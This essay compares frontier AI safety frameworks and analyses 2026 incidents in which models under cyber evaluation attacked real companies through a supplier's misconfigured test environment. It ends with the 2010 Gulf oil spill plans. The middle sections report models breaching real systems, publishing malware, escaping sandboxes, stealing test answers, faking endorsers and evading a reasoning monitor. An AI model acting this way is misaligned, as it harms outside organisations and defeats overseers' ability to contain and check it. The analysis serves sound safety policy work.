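Other fields prepare for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain health threats within a fixed time.

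Mengesha gives an economic explanation. Everybody benefits from a good joint response, but the cost falls on the developer that slows its work or keeps people on standby, so each developer has a reason to leave it to others. A developer also keeps more bargaining power by not revealing what it would do. Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans as a remedy.

This argument draws on the policies and on other fields, without a count of what each developer promised. SaferAI's scores suggest that the gap is only partial, since Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for firm promises to share safety information with governments and industry. But a promise to share information is much less than an agreed plan for what the recipients should do with it.

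### Unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer made an earlier critique in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), written for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, though the views are their own. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none of the five developers had a way to estimate four things: the chance of failing to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance of failing to detect it, the chance of lacking an adequate safeguard, and the risk that remained after accounting for the other three.

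Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it had not examined posed a substantial risk. It is hard to see how a developer could make that case about a danger it does not understand.

They also objected that developers treat evaluation results as the most a model can do, when a test can only establish the least it can do. OpenAI has since accepted this point. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

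Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Many readers will not share that belief, but the complaint about missing estimates does not depend on it. SaferAI's low scores for risk tolerance support the complaint, although the two critiques are not fully independent, since both judge developers by the habits of older industries. Collman and colleagues would rather have a guessed probability than none, because other people could then criticise it and the developer could update it. A developer might reply that an invented probability would be worse than none.

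### How the clause on competitors changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. GovAI traces this exception through the later frameworks.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that the rival no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

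Google DeepMind took up the idea in February 2025, when it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025 but added more specific provisions. Under the current version, from April 2026, Google may consider rivals' safeguards when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if other public models are as capable and "have few mitigations". The corresponding passage on models that automate AI research includes no such comparison for deployment. For security, Google may accept a level that matches what others apply to similar models.

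Meta built the comparison into the threshold in its first framework, also from February 2025. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. A rival's release could therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold without Meta having to announce that it was relaxing anything.

Meta has since dropped this wording. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. A model can meet that test even if a rival's model could do the same. Meta still compares its models with outside ones, but mainly to anticipate their abilities and risks. The new framework also adds loss of control to the dangers it covers.

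OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework and added one in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, which was still in place when OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's separate document for regulators has no equivalent in its section on accepting risk.

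GovAI found that at least six of thirteen organisations' frameworks compared risk with competitors' models in some way by October 2025. The other two were Microsoft and Amazon, whose wording is less explicit.

### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic still described version 2.2 of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which they found had weakened their frameworks in revisions without explanation.

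In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one capable rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation the old clause covered. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case anyway.

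The new policy also has stricter procedures than the old clause. If a comparison with competitors is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. In the report, Anthropic must explain what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and how that affected the decision. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor.

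Commenting on version 3.0, GovAI thought it better for a developer to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### When a rival's weak safeguards make restraint pointless

Defenders of these clauses argue that one developer's restraint may not make the world safer. Suppose developer A blocks 99% of dangerous requests and developer B, with an equally capable model, blocks 80%. An attacker who knows this will use B's model and succeed 20% of the time. If A saves money by lowering its own figure to 81%, the attacker will still use B's model and succeed just as often. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, they would lose their ability to do safety research.

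GovAI accepts the logic but doubts that its conditions hold. Attackers may not know which model is weaker, or may find it inconvenient to switch. If half the attackers use each model, their average success rate rises from 10.5% to 19.5% when A relaxes. They may also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could alone. With accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, whatever a rival does. The argument is weaker still for loss of control, because if each poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second one roughly doubles the risk.

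The defence is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse by well-informed attackers. In that case, it still applies to safeguards but not to evaluations, because one developer's warning can protect everyone even if its rivals are careless.

### How two clauses can lower both standards

GovAI describes two ways the clauses could erode safety. One developer's defection could lead several others to relax at once, or a series of small reductions could add up unnoticed. The second can happen even if both developers mean to follow a rule as strict as OpenAI's.

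Suppose developers A and B both block 99% of dangerous requests. Each allows itself to relax its safeguards as long as it still blocks one percentage point more than the other. Neither can see all of the other's safeguards, so each underestimates the other's figure by two points. A thinks B blocks 97%, so it lowers its own figure to 98%. B then thinks A blocks 96%, so it lowers its own to 97%.

| Stage | A blocks | B blocks |
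|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 99% |
| A relaxes | 98% | 99% |
| B relaxes | 98% | 97% |
| A relaxes again | 96% | 97% |
| B relaxes again | 96% | 95% |
| After ten moves in all | 90% | 89% |

No single move exceeds two percentage points, and each developer believes throughout that it is the more careful of the two. But if the two safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries a request once on each model would succeed about 2% of the time at the start and about 20% at the end.

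Accurate information would stop the decline, because neither developer would have had a reason to change its own figure if it had known the other's true one. OpenAI's promise to publish evidence when it relaxes its requirements therefore helps, but only if rivals publish too and the figures are comparable. GovAI points out that developers struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and safeguards.

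The clauses also create a common cause of failure. Five developers might have written their safeguards separately and tested them in different ways, but if each has agreed to relax them when a rival does, a single careless release can weaken all five. Anthropic wrote in its current policy that developers had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protection.

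### Which explanation fits which gap

Frameworks can share a gap because developers copied one another, drew on the same source, had the same incentive or faced a problem that nobody has solved. From the evidence, these causes are easier to tell apart for some gaps than for others.

The clearest shared gap is missing oversight. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit. Other industries have long had both, so the gap is not due to the lack of a known solution. Anthropic has a risk officer, so copying Anthropic would have spread the role. Incentives are a more plausible explanation, since an officer who can challenge a release may delay it. However, some companies may have such staff and not mention them in their frameworks.

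Loss of control is probably an unsolved problem, and Stelling and colleagues describe effective measures against it as an open research question. European rules now require developers to assess this danger, so they can no longer avoid the work by leaving it out. OpenAI included it in its document for regulators, with three tiers, but called the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. This is only partial evidence that the problem is hard, because a developer that wanted to do as little as possible might write much the same thing.

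Developers may leave their risk tolerance unquantified because the science is missing or because they have an incentive to, and there is evidence for both explanations. Eight developers scored at least 25% for describing unacceptable harm in words, but none scored above 10% for combining its severity with its probability. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that probability. But a published number is also easy to use against a company, and Collman and colleagues argue that an honest estimate would discourage investors and attract regulators. Almost no developer seeks outside guidance on how much risk to accept, which favours the incentive explanation because seeking guidance would require no scientific advance.

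The failure to look for unlisted risks is harder to explain. People know how to begin, because OpenAI once had a workstream for it and researchers have published methods for open-ended red teaming. Faithfully copying OpenAI's first framework would not have produced the gap. A developer that used METR's nine common elements as a checklist could have missed the search for new risks, because they do not include it, but METR took those elements from frameworks that already existed. An open-ended search also costs money and may create new obligations, so developers may share an incentive to skip it. The evidence does not show whether a common source or a common incentive explains the gap. For the missing response plans that Mengesha describes, an incentive fits better, because other fields have such plans and whoever prepares them bears the cost.

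Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all introduced a competitor clause within about six months of Anthropic's wider version, which suggests imitation. But the clauses have little wording in common and share no stray errors or odd phrases. They also apply the idea differently, with Meta including it in the definition of its threshold and OpenAI in a list of conditions. All of the developers faced the same competitive pressure, which was probably their motive, while Anthropic's example may have made the clause easier to defend. If so, asking developers to write their frameworks separately would not remove the clause. A rule that bound every competitor could remove it, but GovAI found that European law left it unclear whether developers may compare their safeguards against misuse with those of competitors, and that the accompanying code appeared to allow such comparisons for security.

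## One testing supplier and four AI developers, 2026

On 18 September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation in May. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents that summer. All four developers had used evaluations from one outside firm, Irregular, which said that the same fault had caused all the incidents. The developers shared a supplier, but nothing suggests that any of them had copied the fault from another's framework.

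### What the models did

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic and OpenAI say that their models' instructions ruled out internet access. But the test machines were online, and some models treated real systems they found on the internet as part of the exercise. They mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords or using exposed login details.

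The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

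In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant transcripts, which staff came across while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The other developers published less. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose domain name matched the fictional target's. Meta said only that its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's incidents also involved a fictional company with a real company's name.

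| Developer | When the incidents happened | Known scale | How the developer learned of them | When it disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Four incidents in seven runs | Its own reviews, in July and August | 30 July and September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | One website | Irregular, on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | One outside service | Irregular, in late July | 5 August |
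| Google | May | Three companies | Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

### Who told whom

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts and halted its cyber evaluations, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular has said that it notified all the relevant developers in late July, which fits these dates except that Anthropic told Irregular rather than the reverse.

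Some press accounts confuse the incidents' dates or causes. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, which is right for Google's but not for Anthropic's. The report in Claims Journal contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent got online through a previously unknown software flaw. That describes the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI also had an incident caused by a configuration error.

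Accounts of the fault also differ a little. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic mentioned both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

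These accounts are compatible if the environment was normally online and someone had to switch isolation on, but they imply different remedies. If a technician forgot a setting, the developers needed a more careful supplier. But if each side thought the other was responsible for isolation, four developers with four different suppliers might have made the same mistake.

### Evidence for a common cause

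Irregular's spokesperson described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The firm later said the same of Google's. The details support this description, although a supplier has some reason to present several failures as one. In the exercises at three of the four developers, a fictional company had the same name as a real one. Developers who each wrote their own exercises would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The developers' safety frameworks don't seem to share any accidental error of this kind.

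The failure also lasted for months. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. If each of the four developers had independently had a 10% chance of failing to check whether its tests were really offline, the chance of all four failing would have been one in 10,000. Either each developer's chance of skipping the check was much higher than 10%, or they were all relying on Irregular to do it.

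The fault may have affected other clients. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether it had. Four days later, Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) named Google as one of Irregular's customers, more than five weeks before Google said anything publicly. Probably no other client noticed the open connection early and reported it, because Irregular would then have known before July.

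A shared supplier could also cause a failure that is harder to detect. This fault came to light because models broke into real systems and left records of doing so. If Irregular's exercises had instead understated how well models can hack, there would have been no break-ins to reveal the error.

### What each developer could have checked

None of the developers needed a rival's help to find this. Anthropic lists several checks it or Irregular could have made: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the tests, and reading the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if its instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

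Some of these checks are much better than others. In July, Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one. Trying to open a public web page from a test machine would have taken a minute. Targeted searches of the transcripts could still be useful. Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was real in all four of its runs, and Anthropic's later search began by looking for public network addresses.

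### Evaluations as a hazard

The safety frameworks gave developers little reason to make these checks. In METR's list of their nine common elements, evaluations are a way to detect danger, and no element covers harm that an evaluation itself might cause. An individual developer's framework could still include a rule about such harm, but this was evidently not standard. After the incidents, Anthropic admitted that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" and that the company needed to change how it thought about such threats.

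All four developers commit in their frameworks to drawing out a model's full ability in testing, and this shared commitment may have made the tests more dangerous. Testers often do this by switching off the filters that block misuse of released models. Anthropic's models ran without those filters, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's ran with reduced safeguards. Testing at full strength is good practice, but it makes containment more important. Developers who took the practice from one another's frameworks would not have found that point about containment in them.

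This is the case's strongest evidence that similar frameworks cause harm, but it is weak. Developers would want to know what their models can do even without a framework, and Irregular could have made the same error for four clients whose policies had nothing in common.

### Two incidents with other causes

If the supplier were the whole explanation, developers could solve the problem by using several suppliers. Two other incidents that July suggest otherwise.

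In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the evaluation itself. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to a store of software packages. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the software behind that store, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test (OpenAI, 2026). Because OpenAI had isolated the environment, a check for open connections would have found nothing wrong.

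The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

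AISI called its set-up "common practice" in frontier evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and wrote that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it already had a solution.

Together, the incidents suggest a wider shared blind spot. OpenAI, AISI and Irregular's clients all ran highly capable models with weakened safeguards and assumed that the test environment, or the models' restraint, would prevent harm. That assumption was probably reasonable when models were too weak to do much with an open connection. It may have gone out of date for all the organisations at about the same time, even if none had copied it from another.

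Some organisations noticed the consequences sooner than others. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. OpenAI and Hugging Face each detected the intrusion into Hugging Face. But Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for about six months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything.

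The models also behaved differently. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Some of those five may have been too weak to take such actions. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents once it realised the companies were real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs.

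Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment points to a problem with supplier management, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would show something about what models can do. That is a fair correction to the early headlines, but Anthropic has since put more weight on its models' behavior. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. The shared supplier gave the models access to the internet, but what they did with it depended partly on how each developer had trained them.

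### How one disclosure exposed the fault

Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had described a different failure with a different cause, but the disclosure led Anthropic to ask whether its own tests were sealed. Eight days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI received a notice from Irregular about another incident of its own. One developer's discovery helped protect others here because OpenAI was willing to publish something embarrassing.

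Sharing a supplier also helped here. Once Irregular knew about the fault, it knew which clients to warn and could correct the environment for all of them at once. With four separate suppliers, the developers might have had fewer incidents in common, but a warning would have had to pass through more companies to reach them all.

Irregular says it notified the developers in late July and fixed the known problems weeks before September, but the public learned more slowly. Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's first report. The delay probably did little harm to Irregular's other clients, who no longer faced the fault. During those weeks, however, outsiders did not know how many developers one supplier's error had affected, and they needed that number to judge whether the industry depends too heavily on a few testing firms.

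### Whether the fixes are common too

The organisations made similar changes afterwards. Anthropic hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also added a test that reproduces the fault by using a badly configured exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems. By 1 October, AISI had introduced tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring, and had changed how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

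OpenAI went further by having its strongest models attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes this exercise and the company's offline environments for training and testing. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. A developer that copied OpenAI's design without repeating the attack would not know whether its own version had similar holes.

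Some of the remedies are meant to be shared across developers. Irregular said in August that it was writing a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely. OpenAI planned to take part and to bring together other developers, evaluators and national institutes to agree on better practices. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends limited permissions, login credentials that testers can quickly revoke, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It also warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. If the four developers had followed that advice in January, they would not have relied mainly on an instruction saying "no internet access" for protection.

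Developers lose little by all adopting a rule as basic as checking that an offline test is offline. Variety is more useful in monitoring, because nobody yet knows which methods work. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. If every developer had installed that second kind, they would all have missed it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers moved quickly to lock down their tests while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

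The reviews are also becoming concentrated in one organisation, METR. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate its incidents, AISI intends to do the same, and OpenAI engaged METR together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the Hugging Face incident. A reviewer with access to all three cases can make comparisons that no developer could. It could also overlook the same thing in all three, so OpenAI's use of two reviewers is a sensible precaution.

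## The oil companies' near-identical spill plans, 2010

The warning signs in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill were in the companies' written plans, unlike the AI developers' common fault, which nobody could have found by reading a safety framework because it lay in a supplier's test machines. BP's rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil was still pouring from the well on 15 June, when a House of Representatives subcommittee questioned the American heads of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The same firm had written all five companies' plans for a large spill in the Gulf.

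### What the plans shared

Each plan was more than 500 pages long. Edward Markey, who chaired the subcommittee, said that the contents were 90% identical and that the covers had the same pictures in different colours (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, transcript, 2013). He didn't explain how his staff had arrived at 90%, so the figure is only a rough guide.

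*Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) points out that BP and ExxonMobil gave the same instruction for a well that nobody could shut off. Each would activate its plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation", with only the company's name changed. Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said that The Response Group, the firm that wrote the plans, had itself described them as "cookie cutter". The firm's copyright notice appears in BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009).

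| Shared feature | Companies |
|---|---|
| The Response Group as author | All five |
| Marine Spill Response Corporation as equipment contractor | All five |
| The same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi | All five |
| The same contractor to organise oil removal | BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell |
| The same text on an uncontrolled well | BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil |
| Protection of walruses | BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil |
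| A dead expert's telephone number | BP, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil |

Shell's spill plan differed most from the others. It did not mention walruses, and Shell gave the committee a separate plan for regaining control of a well. But that separate plan relied on two methods BP had already tried without success: the "top kill", in which engineers pump heavy mud into the well, and the "junk shot", in which they try to clog the leak with debris.

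### Walruses and a dead expert

The plans covered walruses, which Markey said have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported in *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place To Deal With a Spill* that the plans also covered sea lions and seals, which do not live there either. The plans named as an expert Peter Lutz, a University of Miami marine scientist who had died in 2005, about four years before the companies filed them.

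These errors almost certainly came from copying, whereas the origin of the weaknesses common to AI frameworks is less clear. Companies working separately are very unlikely to have put the same dead man's phone number in three plans and walruses in four. The errors were mostly harmless. The mention of walruses would not have slowed a cleanup crew, and ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that the phone numbers still worked and that the plan named many other people to contact. A mistake in BP's plan could have mattered a little more, because a link for an equipment supplier led to a Japanese shopping site, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?* by PEER, a watchdog group for public employees.

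The errors matter mainly as evidence of how carefully people had read the plans. Anyone who knows where walruses live could have spotted that mistake. If four oil companies and a federal agency missed it, they probably had not closely examined the harder technical claims, such as how much oil the response crews could collect.

### Planned capacity and actual recovery

According to Waxman, BP stated in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. Chevron and Shell each gave a figure above 200,000 barrels, and ExxonMobil gave one above 150,000. At the time of the hearing, government scientists estimated that BP's well was leaking between 20,000 and 40,000 barrels a day. Even ExxonMobil's figure, the lowest of the four, was almost four times the top of that range.

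BP was then capturing about 15,500 barrels a day through a cap it had fitted over the well during the emergency. The plans relied mainly on collecting oil at the surface, which was much harder. Subcommittee member Lois Capps cited a document from Transocean, the rig's owner, according to which crews rarely recover more than 15% of the oil even in the best circumstances. At that rate, crews would have collected at most 6,000 of 40,000 barrels a day.

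The national commission that investigated the disaster cited an even larger figure from BP's plan, which said its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. That was almost ten times the highest estimate of the flow, according to the commission's text in *BP's Role*, a page from the International Association of Drilling Contractors. The commission was probably counting all the contractors' equipment, whereas Waxman was citing the size of spill that BP said it could handle. Either way, the spill quickly overwhelmed the contractors.

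Much of the error came from how companies calculated capacity. Federal rules let them count a skimmer, a device that lifts oil off the water, at 20% of its manufacturer's rated pumping speed over 24 hours. That formula is based on how much liquid a pump can move, not how much oil a crew can find and reach, especially in rough seas or after dark. Even if the five companies had written their plans separately, they could have used the same formula and all overestimated how much oil they could recover.

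### How the regulator approved the plans

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, approved all five plans. It also collected the government's drilling revenue, and the national commission concluded that it had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported. That gave the agency a reason not to look too hard for problems that would delay a permit.

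MMS also helped shape the plans' contents. Tillerson told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that regulation prescribed much of each plan, and that companies had to calculate their worst case using methods set by MMS and the Coast Guard. He said the walruses came from a broad study of marine mammals, and that many such studies were part of the agency's own environmental statements. If he was right, MMS was checking the companies' work against material it had helped supply, so the mention of walruses probably would not have stood out to its reviewers.

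MMS may also have lacked the expertise to challenge the plans. After the blowout, it had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's efforts to stop the leak, according to commission staff findings reported in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010) reports that the government brought in more outside experts once the limits of the agency's scientific knowledge became clear. Both accounts describe the emergency rather than the approvals, but an agency that could not follow the engineering in May 2010 probably did not understand it much better a year earlier.

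Other agencies could have provided a second check, but the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, had no role in reviewing BP's plan, according to the record of a later U.S. House hearing. The Coast Guard would command the response to any large spill, so the department had good reason to ask whether the equipment would work. The commission recommended that every federal agency with responsibility for spills take part in future reviews.

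### Clarke's fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans of this kind "fantasy documents". They are plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control, and they reassure the public and regulators without a record of success. His examples included American plans for surviving a nuclear war, an evacuation plan for a nuclear power station on Long Island, and plans written for a large oil spill in Alaska before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989.

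The planners who write a fantasy document may believe it, so it need not be a lie. Clarke argued that planners often treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. They might plan for a nuclear war, for example, as if it were a very bad hurricane. They can then point to real experience, even though they can learn little from it about the unfamiliar disaster.

The Gulf plans fit this description well. The American response system had dealt with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, but planning for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well was deficient. The contractors, boats and dispersant existed and had worked on smaller spills, but the idea that they could deal with a deepwater blowout was a fantasy. BP's only tested method of stopping one was to spend months drilling a relief well,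 a second well that meets the first underground.

The commission judged that a massive spill had been foreseeable. In the late 1970s, a well called Ixtoc 1 blew out in Mexican waters of the same gulf and leaked for about nine months. That well was not in deep water, but it showed how long a blowout could continue.

Bart Stupak, another congressman at the hearing, thought ExxonMobil had prepared more carefully for the media than for a spill. Its plan had 40 pages on the media, including 13 pre-written press releases, and nine pages on removing oil. This fits Clarke's idea that such plans are meant to reassure. The media section was also the main place where Stupak found ExxonMobil had gone beyond the common text. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and a company needs to answer questions during a spill.

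ExxonMobil's promise was also too vague for a regulator to test, because almost any response would have satisfied it. The company told the committee before the hearing that it was prepared to meet all its permit commitments, including those for a worst case. When Stupak asked how, Tillerson replied that the plan committed the company to respond only "to the maximum extent practicable" and did not guarantee that oil would stay off the shore. He conceded that when such spills happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them".

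### Whether copying caused the failure

Copying did not cause the blowout, and it probably did not cause the weak response either. If each company had written its own plan in June 2009, it would still have had the same contractors and no proven way to contain a deep-water blowout quickly. Shell's case supports this, because its text differed more than the others' but its methods were no better.

A common incentive explains the missing equipment better than copying does. Markey calculated that the companies had spent an average of $20 million a year on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response, or roughly a thousandth of their profits. The law also capped what a company would owe for economic damage, and ConocoPhillips's chief executive agreed that the cap most likely needed to rise. The problem was difficult, but the companies could apparently solve it. Within eight weeks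 of the explosion, BP was capturing thousands of barrels a day with equipment it had adapted or designed after the well blew out.

Still, copying may have helped to hide the gap. To write its own plan, a company must ask its engineers how they would stop a leak a mile down, and one of them might admit that they could not. Buying a finished plan lets the company skip that conversation. MMS might also have taken five matching plans as a sign that the industry agreed on what would work, when all five reflected one firm's opinion. Nobody at the hearing produced direct evidence of either effect, but both are plausible.

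More experimentation by individual companies with ways to contain a blowout could have been very valuable, because a single success would have protected all five companies. The heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips told the committee that they had made available everything they had for the response, and Shell's said it had provided experts, equipment and facilities. If any of the four had owned a device that could contain a deep-water blowout, BP could have borrowed it. Separately written plans would have helped only if they had led someone to build such a device.

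The companies did differ in how they drilled, and a strict common standard might have helped there. Tillerson said that ExxonMobil would have used a different well design and a different cement, and would have tested the cement before removing the heavy mud that held back the oil and gas. The heads of Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell also criticised the way BP had drilled. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and BP's Lamar McKay replied that the design was not unusual for the Gulf. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, already had standards for cementing, but companies could ignore them without penalty. A single badly drilled well can cause a disaster, so every company needs to meet the standard.

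### The industry's reply

Tillerson defended the similarity of the plans, saying that the companies shared boats, skimmers and booms (floating barriers), so their plans relied on the same resources. "What we really should have is a unified plan," he said, because it did not matter whose well had the problem. Parker Griffith, a congressman from Alabama, added that airlines have similar disaster plans and that hospital emergency rooms across the country treat chest pain in much the same way.

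Much of this is right, since large spills are rare and five separate fleets would sit idle most of the time. But the comparison with emergency rooms weakens the oil companies' case. Doctors treat chest pain every day and can see which patients recover, so they have evidence about how well a common procedure works. Nobody had ever used the oil companies' common procedure on a large deep-water blowout.

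When two companies rely on the same equipment and need it at once, both of their responses can also fail. Another congressman, Michael Doyle, said that federal officials had warned they could not handle a second large spill while BP's continued. ExxonMobil's plan relied on the contractor already struggling with BP's oil, so the plan offered even less protection during those months than before. By then, President Obama had halted work on all 33 deep-water drilling rigs in the Gulf.

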